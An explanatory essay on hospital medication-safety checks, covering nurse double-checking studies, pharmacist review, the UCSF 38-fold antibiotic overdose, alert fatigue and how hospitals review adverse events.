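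In a chemotherapy simulation published in 2010, ten nurses each checked 14 infusion pumps, using two different checklists. They caught 80% to 90% of pump programming errors, which they could find by comparing numbers, but none of the 30 errors of clinical judgment, where the dose or drug was wrong for that patient. One checklist had told them to stop and ask whether the order made sense. Adding a more specific instruction, to compare the patient's wristband with the drug label, raised detection of wrong-patient errors from 15% to 80%.

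Working in a team doesn't always reduce effort. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments in which people searched blurred images for a rare target letter. In the first, nobody saw a partner's results, and people who believed they were half of a team searched for as long as people working alone. Two team members together found 71% of the targets, while one person alone found 40%. Two independent people searching at that solo rate would have found just under 65% between them. In the second, people who could see their partner's marks spent less time searching, though the teams still outperformed individuals. With about 20 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a small amount of loafing. The results suggest that hiding the first answer helps to preserve effort, but the nurses in the Sydney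 team's trial loafed even when policy called for independent checks.

All these simulations probably overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary work. The trial included more than one error for every two doses, and the nurses knew that researchers were testing them. Cymek points out that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and serious medication errors are rare on most shifts.

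An earlier trial gives a more favourable picture of pairs. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to check medicines singly or together for a simulated patient. Double-checking raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, and of a wrong weight-based dose from 9% to 33%. Both results are higher than the roughly 79% and 17% expected if two nurses had checked independently, each at the single-checking rate. Discussion may have helped some pairs, though the groups were too small to establish this. It also did harm in some pairs, when the first nurse voiced a concern and the second gave false reassurance or hurried them along.

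### An intensive care unit that stopped

Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan had tried at least four times in five years to get its nurses to follow the double-checking policy more closely, but errors had not fallen. After another error in 2019, staff in its children's intensive care unit asked a human factors specialist, an expert in how people interact with their tasks and equipment, to lead the investigation. *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes what the team found.

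When a nurse scanned a high-risk medicine, the computer locked until a colleague signed. Finding that colleague took 7.5 minutes on average and as long as 32. The team concluded that hospitals had wrongly assumed redundancy, which engineers developed for machines, would work the same way for people. It also suspected that the delay made nurses hurry, the opposite of what the policy intended.

The unit removed the requirement for most high-risk medicines but kept it for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition. Nurses could still ask a colleague when they had a question. In the first year, recorded errors involving the affected medicines fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Checks Don’t Do It Again* (2024) summarises a later, larger analysis of 37,968 doses given to 4,417 children over 40 months. The analysis found no significant difference in reported errors, length of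 stay or deaths. Giving a medicine took 9.7 minutes with a double check and 1.94 minutes with a single check.

These results show that the unit dropped the rule without obvious disaster, but they are weaker evidence that the checks had caught nothing. The unit compared one period with another, so other changes could have affected the result. It also counted only errors that staff reported, and a second nurse is one of the people who might notice and report an error. Removing that nurse could therefore lower the recorded rate even if just as many children received the wrong dose.

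The unit also had other safeguards. Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy that publishes a weekly safety column, suspects that barcode scanning and computerised dose calculation had already taken over much of the second nurse's job. Its column also describes an error that such technology missed. A doctor ordered 100 units of insulin for a man who normally took 10. The nurse scanned his wristband and the drug, and the computer confirmed that everything matched the order. The nurse reconsidered whether the dose made sense only after giving the injection, and then treated him for low blood sugar. A second nurse who only compared the syringe with the order would also have approved the dose.

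### The price of a second nurse

Westbrook's observers timed 803 checks at a Sydney hospital and found that each took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. At about 1,800 doses a day, the hospital spent about 133 nursing hours daily on required checks, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts. The researchers put the cost at about A$2.7 million a year. They did not count the time nurses spent looking for one another.

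Whether this time is well spent depends on how many errors the checks prevent. An early ward trial recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. *Double checking the administration of medicines*, a review of research up to October 2010, found no other randomised trial in a clinical setting. According to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the researchers who ran the trial questioned whether such a small difference mattered clinically. At 6.4 minutes a check, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of a second nurse's time. That calculation combines figures from two different hospitals, and the trial may have missed many errors, in which case the true figure would be lower. A hospital could reasonably spend 124 hours to prevent a fatal potassium overdose, but could hardly justify it to prevent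 a missed vitamin.

Double-checking also takes nurses' time away from other patients. Westbrook argues that nurses could use that time to notice when a child is deteriorating, and that searching for a second checker delays pain relief and antibiotics. Nobody has yet measured how much harm these delays cause or how much good the freed time would do.

### Should hospitals end the requirement?

Westbrook wants nurses to decide for themselves when a dose needs a second check. Since the 1960s, nursing has become a university-educated profession, and hospitals have added barcodes, electronic charts and automatic dispensing. She thinks making every check independent would not solve the problem, because early-career nurses gained nothing from it in the trial and nurses overwhelmingly said they couldn't do it on a busy ward.

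ISMP also tells hospitals to reserve second checks for a few points where an error would be especially dangerous and no better safeguard exists, rather than require them for every high-risk medicine or every child. Barcode scanning is more reliable for confirming the drug and the patient, for example, but a second nurse may be the best protection against a wrongly programmed pump. ISMP notes that in cancer care, several people may recalculate a patient's body surface area while nobody checks that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. Having one of them check the day instead would add protection without adding work.

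The two sides disagree more sharply about the evidence. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review that Westbrook co-wrote, examined 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. ISMP replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that six of the studies measured only whether nurses followed the policy, and that all seven that compared error rates found fewer errors with double-checking. Westbrook's team counted three of those seven as showing no effect, and most of the seven were of poor or fair quality. ISMP was right that weak studies can't show that a practice is useless, but such studies also give hospitals little reason to make it compulsory.

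ISMP's claim that independent checks detect up to 95% of errors is a poor guide to nurses at the bedside. ISMP uses the figure to calculate that a second check could reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. But the 95% comes from pharmacies. *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (Pharmacy Times, 2003) reports that researchers who planted errors in simulated pharmacy orders and medication carts found detection rates of 93% to 97%. That task is largely matching a product to an order, away from the interruptions of a ward. ISMP's own table of studies includes much lower rates, such as 58% in anaesthesia and the 33% that Douglass and colleagues found for dosing errors.

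The 2026 trial gives a more realistic estimate. If 10% of doses contained an error before any check, a nurse working alone would leave errors in about 3.4% of doses, and two nurses checking independently would leave them in about 2.2%. The second nurse would prevent about 12 errors in every 1,000 doses. ISMP's calculation puts the figure at 95, partly because it doesn't account for the errors one careful nurse would have caught anyway.

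Evidence on ISMP's selective approach is thin. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units double-checking only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units double-checking every drug. But units with no second check did not report significantly more errors than units that checked every drug. Differences in how willingly staff report errors could easily produce this pattern.

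If nurses decide when to ask for a second check, a nurse who is mistaken but feels no doubt may never ask. A short list of required checks would catch some of these mistakes if the checks are independent and staff have time to make them. Such a list is easier to defend than a rule covering most medicines or no rule at all. Hospitals may also want two signatures on opioids and other controlled drugs to deter theft, an effect that studies of medication errors don't measure.

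British researchers are preparing a better test. *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*, by Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), sets out a 12-month feasibility study in six hospital services. The study will make single-checking the default and remove the computer's requirement for a second signature. Newly qualified and temporary nurses can use a "supported single check", in which they prepare and check the medicine alone but briefly consult a colleague about one specific difficulty, such as a complex calculation. Observers will watch nurses give medicines before and after the change, so the study won't rely only on errors that staff report. If it goes well, a randomised trial will follow.

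## Pharmacist review and a 38-fold overdose in San Francisco

Two nurses can correctly check a syringe against a doctor's order and still give a dangerous dose, because the order itself may be wrong. Hospitals rely mainly on pharmacists to catch such errors. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), as at teaching hospitals generally, a pharmacist must approve each order before it reaches the nurse. The UCSF physician Robert Wachter describes the rule in *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*.

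A pharmacist's review differs from a second nurse's check in several ways. Pharmacists train for years in drugs alone, whereas the safety researcher Lucian Leape says in the Harvard Gazette (2000) that doctors spend 5% of their time thinking about them. Pharmacists also work from different information, such as usual dose ranges, the patient's other medicines and tests of kidney function. *Pharmacist interventions reduce drug errors by 66%* (1999) reports that, in past studies, doctors made most prescribing errors because they lacked essential facts about the drug or the patient. A pharmacist can also hold an order until somebody resolves the problem. A reviewer with different knowledge and data should share fewer blind spots with the doctor than a second doctor would.

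### What pharmacists catch

For one week in early 2002, pharmacists at a 700-bed teaching hospital in Chicago kept every order in which they found a prescribing error. They collected 1,111 errors, about 62 for every 1,000 orders. The count shows that pharmacists stop many mistakes, but we can't calculate their miss rate from it because it excludes the errors they overlooked.

Some errors happen after the pharmacist's review. In a children's hospital where pharmacists reviewed every order, half of the potentially harmful errors occurred when staff gave the drug, according to *Prevention of pediatric medication errors by hospital pharmacists*, a summary on the American patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet.

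Leape led the best-known study of whether pharmacists reduce harm, *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events* (1999). A senior pharmacist joined the morning rounds of an intensive care unit in Boston, stayed afterwards to answer questions, and was on call for the rest of the day. The researchers then searched the records of randomly selected patients for preventable harm caused by prescribing errors.

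| Preventable harm from prescribing errors, per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unit with a pharmacist on rounds | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| Comparison unit | 10.9 | 12.4 |

The 66% fall amounts to about one harmful event prevented for every 145 days of patient care. The comparison unit makes hospital-wide improvement a less likely explanation. But the study followed one pharmacist on one unit, which the researchers did not choose at random, so the pharmacist's skill or some local change could account for part of the effect.

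The pharmacist on rounds prevented errors as well as detecting them, in the terms used for nuclear plants, because doctors could ask about a drug before they ordered it. The result is therefore weak evidence about a pharmacist who approves finished orders from a screen on another floor.

*Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care* (2003) describes a later study on general wards in Detroit, where preventable harm was 78% lower when pharmacists joined rounds. But the ward with pharmacists on rounds had two pharmacy staff and the comparison ward had one, so extra staffing may explain some of the benefit.

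The benefit looks much smaller in a broader estimate. *Tackling medication errors* (Guntschnig, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which pharmacists' interventions made a patient about one-seventh less likely to suffer harm from a drug. The two figures may be compatible, because Leape's team counted only preventable harm from prescribing. If such harm made up a little over a fifth of all harm from drugs, preventing two-thirds of it would reduce the total by about one-seventh.

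A randomised trial in 72 British general practices tested what a pharmacist adds to a computer. Avery, Rodgers and colleagues describe it in *A pharmacist-led information technology intervention for medication errors (PINCER)*. All the practices received computer-generated lists of patients at risk, such as people with asthma whose doctor had prescribed a beta-blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways. In one group, a pharmacist also met the doctors, agreed a plan and helped them carry it out. After six months, those practices had significantly less hazardous prescribing than the ones that received only the lists. The University of Nottingham's *In-house pharmacists can help GPs reduce prescribing errors* (2012) put the reduction at up to 50%.

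The effect shrank when health authorities extended the scheme to 370 practices in the English East Midlands. Rodgers, Taylor and colleagues (2022) tracked 11 kinds of risky prescription in *Scaling-up a pharmacist-led information technology intervention (PINCER) to reduce hazardous prescribing*. The share of at-risk patients receiving one fell from 26.4% to 20.1% after six months. After adjusting for existing trends and differences between practices, they attributed a 16.7% reduction to the scheme at six months and 15.3% at twelve. The twelve-month figure is based on far fewer patients. The study also had no randomised comparison group, so other changes in the practices could have contributed.

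PINCER takes place after a doctor has prescribed, so it is closer to an audit than to a second signature. It worked better than lists alone, which suggests that besides finding an error, somebody has to persuade a busy doctor to act on it.

### How one tablet became 38½

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came to UCSF Benioff Children's Hospital for a routine colonoscopy. He took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day to prevent infections. Extracts from Wachter's book, posted on the blog Isegoria, describe how his Septra order went wrong.

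The boy weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required doctors to order by weight for children under 40 kg. The resident, a doctor still in training, ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which the computer converted to 193 mg. The standard tablet contains 160 mg, 17% less than the calculated dose, and a second policy barred the pharmacist from approving an order if the two differed by more than 5%. The pharmacist texted the resident: "Dose rounded by >5%. Correct dose 160 mg. Pls reorder."

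The resident reopened the order, typed "160" and clicked "Accept". For children under 40 kg, the hospital had made milligrams per kilogram the default dose unit. The computer multiplied 160 by the patient's weight, 38.6 kg, and produced an order for about 6,180 mg.

The software warned the resident of an overdose, and she dismissed the warning. It then warned the pharmacist, who also dismissed it, as Wachter recounts in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* The order showed 160, the number the pharmacist had asked for. In a talk summarised in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), Wachter explained that staff saw the correct number and did not notice that the unit was wrong.

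The order went next to a packaging robot the hospital had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The robot sealed the tablets in bar-coded packets and bound them on about half a dozen plastic rings. Pharmacists no longer checked its work. Nicholas Carr's blog, Rough Type, quotes a passage in which the pharmacist in the case told Wachter that the hospital had dropped that step because the robot was so expensive and so accurate.

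The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward that night. The number of tablets seemed large to her. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. She scanned a packet, and the computer confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. Salber notes in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that the boy's mother had also told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure.

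He swallowed all of them. About six hours later, a doctor looking into the boy's numbness and confusion noticed the dose. The boy had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

### The right order, or the order carried out faithfully

Some of these safeguards checked whether the order was right for the patient, while others checked only whether staff and machines carried it out as written.

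| Layer | What it compared | What it checked |
|---|---|---|
| Order screen | Nothing | Neither; it supplied a unit that the resident had not chosen |
| 5% rule | Calculated dose with tablet size | Whether the tablets matched the order |
| Overdose alerts | Dose with a safe limit | Whether the order was right |
| Pharmacist's approval | Order with knowledge of the drug and the patient | Whether the order was right |
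| Packaging robot | Tablets with the order | Faithful execution |
| Bar-code scan | Packet and patient with the order | Faithful execution |
| Nurse's own judgment | Number of tablets with her experience | Whether the order was right |

The 5% rule shows how much the two kinds of check can differ. It blocked the original order, which was harmless, but the overdose met it because 38½ tablets contain 6,160 mg, within 0.3% of the amount ordered.

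Two alerts flagged the dose, and each time a person chose to keep it. An account in The Hospitalist describes the safeguards this way, but nothing flagged the dose after the pharmacist approved it. From then on, the robot and the scanner worked as intended, treating the order as correct.

Like Citibank's warning that funds would leave the bank, the scan would have given the same result whether or not there was a mistake. The nurse still took it as an answer to her doubt. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output and look less hard for its errors. The screen could have made the scan's limits clearer with the more accurate message "Matches the order", instead of one that seemed to confirm the dose.

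Scanners have missed similar errors elsewhere. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes an order for lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, that a pharmacist entered into the system as lamivudine, an antiviral. The bar-code check and the dispensing cabinet both accepted the wrong drug. A doctor found the mistake while reading the patient's medication list.

Checks on execution still matter, because a correct order can be carried out wrongly at the bedside. In a case on AHRQ PSNet, a doctor correctly ordered 800 mg of the seizure drug phenytoin. The nurse read it as 8,000 mg, and the patient died within minutes of the infusion. The right dose needed four vials, so the wrong one would have needed about 32. As in San Francisco, the quantity was a clue that comparing labels could not provide. AHRQ PSNet's *Right Place, Right Drug, Wrong Strength* describes a scanner that compares the dose with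 the order, which is well suited to catching this kind of error.

A check on the order is only as good as the data it uses. In AHRQ PSNet's *Weighty Mistake*, a nurse recorded a 25-pound child's weight as 25 kilograms, more than double the true weight, and nobody else in the emergency department noticed. Any software or pharmacist calculating the dose from that record would have approved too much, so this one error could make every later calculation wrong. The child received four oversized doses but luckily had only mild diarrhoea.

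Carr argues that a pharmacist or technician preparing the boy's tablets by hand would almost certainly have noticed something wrong, and the physician who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2015) makes much the same point in *The downsides of automating health care*. They are probably right about this case. A person counting tablets is officially only carrying out the order, but most people would stop at 38½ tablets of a common antibiotic. Automating the count removed that unofficial check without anyone deciding to.

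This doesn't make hand-packing safer overall, since people miscount, and one case can't show how often. But Guntschnig and colleagues cite a review that found no strong evidence that automated dispensing reduces medication errors. UCSF could have kept most of the benefit of both methods by letting the robot pack everything and sending a pharmacist only the packages with an unusual number of tablets.

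### Why two people dismissed a correct warning

The overdose alerts were the only automatic safeguard that detected the error. Wachter points to the number of alerts to explain why two capable people ignored them. In a month, UCSF's doctors received about 30,000 medication alerts and its pharmacists about 160,000, or more than 5,000 a day. Even ordering Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child triggered an alert, according to *The Doctor*, another chapter of his book. When most warnings turn out not to matter, people pay less attention to them, which is known as alert fatigue.

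It can set in even when the alert itself is fairly accurate. Suppose that 1% of orders are wrong, and that an alert catches 90% of these but also fires on 5% of correct orders. Out of 10,000 orders, 100 are wrong, and the alert fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 495 of the 9,900 correct orders. Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, are real. In general, if a fraction p of orders are wrong, and the alert fires on a fraction s of wrong orders and f of correct ones, then

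share of alerts that are real = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

| Wrong orders | Wrong orders that trigger the alert | Correct orders that trigger it | Alerts per 10,000 orders | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 595 | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 189 | 48% |
| 1 in 550 | 90% | 5% | 515 | 3% |

Reducing false alarms to 1% of correct orders triples the share of alerts that are real, while making the alert catch every error barely changes it. Rarer errors also mean more false alarms for each real one. The last row uses the rate of potentially life-threatening errors in English general practice, which Rodgers and colleagues put at one in 550 prescription items.

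Clinicians who have learned that about six in seven alerts are false will be tempted to click through them without reading. If they act on only a tenth of the real alerts, a system that flags 90 of 100 errors will stop nine. A less sensitive system that flagged 60 of them, but raised so few false alarms that clinicians acted on four-fifths of its real alerts, would stop 48.

Records from working hospitals are closer to the pessimistic case. At one American academic medical centre, up to 92% of some 28,000 alerts a month led to no change in the order. Not all of those alerts were false, since a doctor may override a valid warning, sometimes with good reason. Pharmacists may be worse placed than doctors. At least one hospital hides some low-risk alerts from other staff but shows all of them to pharmacists "as a safety measure", so the person responsible for the final review of an order sees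 the most low-risk alerts. A pharmacist who sees that the doctor has already overridden a warning may also assume that the doctor had a reason.

By contrast, Wachter found that aviation engineers work hard to suppress false alarms in the cockpit, and well under 10% of flights have any alert at all. Pilots take warnings seriously, sometimes too seriously. When the psychologist Kathleen Mosier tested experienced airline pilots in a simulator, all 21 who saw an engine-fire warning shut down an undamaged engine, even though other instruments suggested a false alarm. Two-thirds of them later remembered a second sign of fire that had never appeared.

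Wachter recommends reviewing the alerts one by one and removing those that people always dismiss. That would reduce needless interruptions, but a high dismissal rate does not reliably show that an alert is useless. Tired clinicians dismiss good warnings along with bad ones, and a hospital that looked only at dismissal rates might have removed the alert that detected the boy's 38-fold overdose.

Ranking alerts by severity seems safer. A dose 10% above the limit might get a quiet note on the screen, while software could block a dose ten times the limit until a senior pharmacist releases it, much as limits blocked most of the Citigroup trader's mistaken order. Extreme doses are rare, so the block would seldom interrupt anyone. PINCER also succeeded partly because its pharmacists brought doctors a short list of well-chosen hazards instead of every possible interaction.

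### AI that is usually right

AI decision-support software could raise fewer false alarms by taking more of the patient's record into account, but pharmacists may also come to trust it too much. In *Dear Abby PharmD, Should I second-guess AI's Every Move?*, Atherton (2026) answers a letter from a pharmacist whose workplace had recently adopted a newer AI platform that flags drug interactions and suggests doses for patients with weak kidneys. It had been right so often that the pharmacist had started clicking through its alerts without reading the full reasoning, and a technician joked about "the AI's yes-man". Then the platform missed a problem that depended on context.

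A letter to an advice column is an anecdote and can't show how often this happens. In this case, as at UCSF, the second check had largely stopped, but for a different reason. UCSF's staff clicked past alerts because most were not worth reading, while this pharmacist clicked because the software was nearly always right.

Guntschnig and colleagues report that AI techniques show promise in predicting harm from drugs and detecting it early. But a hospital deciding how to use such software in its pharmacy needs to know how many wrong orders the pharmacist and the software catch together, and which ones both miss.

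An invented example shows why the software's own accuracy isn't enough. Suppose the software flags 80% of wrong orders, and a pharmacist working alone catches 70%. If the pharmacist still reviews every order with full attention, and the two miss errors independently, together they catch 94%. If the pharmacist looks only at flagged orders, they catch at most 80% together. That 80% would still beat the pharmacist alone, so a before-and-after comparison would show an improvement but not the 14 percentage points lost. To measure that loss, researchers would have to plant errors that the software misses and count how many the pharmacists find with and without its help.

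### When the pharmacist objects

Pharmacists and doctors rarely reach a standoff when they talk to each other. In Leape's study, doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations. The pharmacist may nearly always have been right, but the setting must have helped too. The pharmacist was a senior colleague standing beside the doctors while they were still deciding, and agreeing was easy.

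An objection to a finished order takes more effort on both sides. The pharmacist usually contacts the prescriber, who may explain the order or change it. *Dangerous Dapsone*, an AHRQ PSNet commentary on a wrongly filled prescription, recommends telephoning the doctor and concludes that the pharmacy should not have dispensed the drug as written, whatever caused the confusion. If the pharmacist and prescriber still disagree, the pharmacist can normally refuse to release the drug and take the question to a senior doctor.

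That refusal makes the pharmacist's approval a veto, which stops more bad orders but has the drawback that Sah and Stiglitz identified of also delaying more good ones. The doctor may have a sound reason for an unusual dose, and in an emergency the delay can do more harm than the dose would. A hospital does better to name in advance a third person who can decide quickly than to let either profession win automatically. While the patient waits for that decision, the hospital should provide any part of the treatment that nobody disputes.

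The law gives pharmacists a reason to object. In one American case, a doctor prescribed three times the typical dose of a drug, and the pharmacist dispensed it. The patient had a stroke after the first dose and later died, and a jury held the pharmacist responsible for $250,000 of the $1 million it awarded. In an Ohio case described on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog, a pharmacist approved an infusion for a child after seeing an empty bag of ordinary 0.9% saline beside it. The infusion contained 23% saline, the child died, and the county prosecuted the pharmacist. Fear of liability or prosecution can make pharmacists more careful, but it can also encourage them to object over trifles, and doctors then learn to dismiss their messages as they dismiss alerts.

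The UCSF pharmacist used their authority to stop an order over a difference of 33 mg that posed no danger. The resident made the catastrophic error while making the correction the pharmacist requested. A correction is a new order and needs a fresh review, preferably by someone who didn't request it, because the person who asked for "160" will be satisfied to see "160". Hospitals could also let pharmacists round a dose to the nearest tablet themselves, so that the prescriber doesn't have to re-enter the order. PINCER's pharmacists sometimes made agreed changes directly. Somebody should still confirm what the pharmacist entered.

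The nurse could also have stopped the overdose by not giving the tablets. She rightly doubted the order in time, but acting on her doubt meant interrupting a busy superior about an order that a doctor, a pharmacist and a computer all appeared to support. The boy was taking the antibiotic only to prevent infections, so he could safely have waited while she telephoned the pharmacy.

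## Case conferences and the review of adverse events

The nurse in San Francisco who doubted the dose would have had to interrupt a busy colleague to discuss it. Case conferences set aside time for such discussions. Some take place while doctors are still treating the patient, when a colleague's question can prevent harm. Others follow a bad outcome and can help only later patients.

### Discussing cases before harm occurs

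Emergency doctors often make decisions alone, without the ward rounds and handovers that give patients elsewhere in a hospital a second opinion. In an early French study of emergency patients, researchers found that the involvement of more than one doctor was the only factor associated with fewer adverse events. They then designed a randomised trial, CHARMED, to test whether consulting a colleague would itself reduce errors. *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) describes the plan for the trial.

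Six French emergency departments each took part for two periods of ten weekdays. In one period, doctors worked as usual. In the other, they paired up three times a day and presented all their current patients to each other, covering the history, findings, test results, treatment and plan. The researchers randomly selected 14 patients a day from each department, 1,680 in all. Reviewers who did not know which period a patient came from then searched the charts for errors.

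These were primed checks, since the colleague heard the first doctor's plan before commenting. The protocol includes two sample conversations. In one, a doctor describes a man with a probable kidney stone, and the colleague replies, "OK. Next patient?" In the other, a doctor describes a woman with a flare-up of chronic lung disease. The colleague asks for clinical findings that the doctor had left out, learns that she has a temperature of 38.2 °C, and suggests antibiotics and a steroid.

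*Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018) reported the results. The trial defined adverse events more broadly than usual, to include near misses. The rates below for preventable serious events are calculated from the published reductions.

| | Usual care | Cross-checking | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adverse events | 10.7% | 6.4% | 40% (12% to 59%) |
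| Near misses | 5.8% | 3.1% | 47% (15% to 67%) |
| Preventable serious adverse events | about 4.1% | about 2.9% | 29% (−18% to 57%) |

Most of the improvement was in near misses. The fall in preventable serious events could be due to chance, as the interval runs from an 18% increase to a 57% reduction. Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, point out that the trial was too small to settle this and could not account for doctors consulting each other informally during usual care, which may have reduced the measured benefit.

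Doctors held 382 discussions with a median length of nine minutes, according to AJMC, a journal of managed care. That comes to roughly 115 hours of doctors' time, or about three hours for each of the 36 adverse events avoided in the sample. Preventing one error with a second nurse took an estimated 124 hours, although the two studies counted different kinds of error.

Doctors discussed only 68% of the patients in the cross-checking group, even though a research technician went round the department pairing the doctors up. The technician's visits may also have made doctors more careful, as Freund and colleagues acknowledged, so a hospital that adopts the practice without a technician might see a smaller effect. The researchers thought cross-checking worked partly because the colleague saw the case afresh and partly because presenting it made the first doctor reconsider. The trial can't separate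 the two, but the second would help explain why a primed check did so well.

### From public shaming to private meetings

The review of adverse events began with an attempt to shame surgeons. In 1911 Ernest Codman opened a small private hospital in Boston, and he later published the results for all 337 patients, including 123 adverse outcomes. He sorted errors by cause, such as lack of skill, poor judgment or faulty diagnosis, and listed separately the "calamities of surgery" that no surgeon could control. He ended a public meeting in 1915 by unveiling a cartoon of Boston's doctors growing rich from their patients' ignorance (Russell, 2025, *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference*), and nearly all his colleagues shunned him.

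Discussion among colleagues has lasted longer. In 1935 anaesthetists in Philadelphia set up a committee to discuss deaths soon after surgery, and those involved could volunteer to present their own cases. Russell considers this the first modern morbidity and mortality (M&M) conference, a meeting at which clinicians discuss complications and deaths. Since 1983, American hospitals have had to hold such conferences in all their training programmes for doctors.

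Medicine adopted root cause analysis from industrial accident investigation. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has required it after "sentinel events", broadly the most serious unexpected deaths and injuries. A root cause analysis follows similar steps to an M&M conference, but the conference is mainly a teaching meeting, while the analysis is an investigation by a small team that usually takes weeks.

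### How a review proceeds

Suppose an emergency department sends home a man with chest pain, and two days later he returns with a heart attack. The department may find the case by searching its records for warning signs, such as a return within 72 hours that leads to admission. Staff, patients and other departments also report cases. Chathampally, Cooper and colleagues reviewed research on morbidity and mortality (M&M) conferences in emergency medicine. They advise choosing cases with lessons for many clinicians, and they want the conferences to include near misses, even though the name seems to exclude them.

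The reviewers next reconstruct what happened. They read the record, but it may be incomplete, so they also speak to everyone involved as soon as possible, before memories fade. A root cause analysis team arranges the events on a timeline and keeps asking why each one occurred. In this case, the team might find that an abnormal blood test came back 20 minutes after the man left, and that nobody was responsible for reading the results of patients who had gone home.

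The reviewers then separate individual causes from system causes. The doctor's decision to discharge the man before the result arrived was questionable, but the hospital lets patients leave with tests outstanding, so another doctor could easily make the same mistake. Some teams sort the causes on a fishbone diagram, which has branches for people, procedures, equipment, environment and policy.

Chathampally and colleagues recommend referring any concern about a doctor's competence to a separate committee. They argue that criticising one person too early distracts reviewers from faults in the system and discourages others from reporting. They grade this advice as based only on expert opinion. In an earlier article, *Improving surgery* (2013), Russell asked whether the emphasis had shifted too far from individual accountability.

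Finally, the reviewers assign each change to a named person and check later whether it worked. The hospital might stop staff from discharging a patient with chest pain until the last test result is back, then count how many such patients still leave before then. At each meeting of Vanderbilt's conference, attendees hear what has happened to the changes agreed at earlier meetings.

There is little direct evidence that these reviews make patients safer. Chathampally and colleagues cite studies of structured conferences, but many of these measured whether participants liked the conferences or remembered the lessons. CHARMED counted errors in patients' care, so it provides much stronger evidence for discussing cases early than exists for discussing them afterwards.

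### Where reviewers go wrong

Two experts who read the same case often reach different verdicts. In a study Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published in 2001, doctors judged whether better care could have prevented 111 deaths in American veterans' hospitals. The reliability of two reviewers' ratings was 0.34, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) reported that 42 anaesthetists who judged 48 mishaps agreed significantly more than chance would explain, but with so many reviewers, even slight agreement can be statistically significant.

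Chathampally and colleagues recommend reviewing cases as a group, which should even out individual quirks. But if members discuss a case before judging it themselves, they may adopt the most senior person's opinion. CHARMED's reviewers had a better procedure. Two experts judged each suspected error independently, then discussed any disagreement, and a third decided if they still differed.

Reviewers also judge care more harshly when the patient did badly. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. They asked 112 anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate the care. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the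 share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. The related hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once the result is known, that anyone could have foreseen it. A hospital that reviews only bad outcomes will tend to blame its staff too much for those cases and will overlook similar poor decisions when the patient was lucky. One remedy is to give reviewers a summary that stops at the moment of the decision and ask for their judgment before telling them what happened next.

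Even a sound analysis may lead to a weak remedy. In 2018 Peter Hibbert and colleagues published a study of 227 root cause analyses from Victoria, Australia, which contained 1,137 recommendations. They rated 8% of the recommendations strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. Strong actions change equipment or processes so that the error becomes difficult to make, while weak ones, such as training and new policies, rely on people to remember. After the San Francisco overdose, removing the default dose unit would have been a strong action, and telling doctors to check the unit would have been a weak one. Hibbert's team rated actions by type and did not measure how many errors they prevented. Weak actions are tempting because a committee can usually order them at little expense and without anyone else's consent.

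Many cases never reach a review because staff don't report them. They may fear a lawsuit or retaliation, want to protect a colleague, or find the form too long. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranks failure to recognise and report harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth among its ten main concerns for 2026 (*AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*).

### Making it safer to report

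Legal protection removes one reason for clinicians to stay silent. Most American states keep M&M discussions confidential, though Florida is an exception, according to *Morbidity and mortality conferences*. A federal law of 2005 also protects information that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, which analyse reports from many hospitals. This protection does not cover the original medical record, so a patient who sues can still obtain it.

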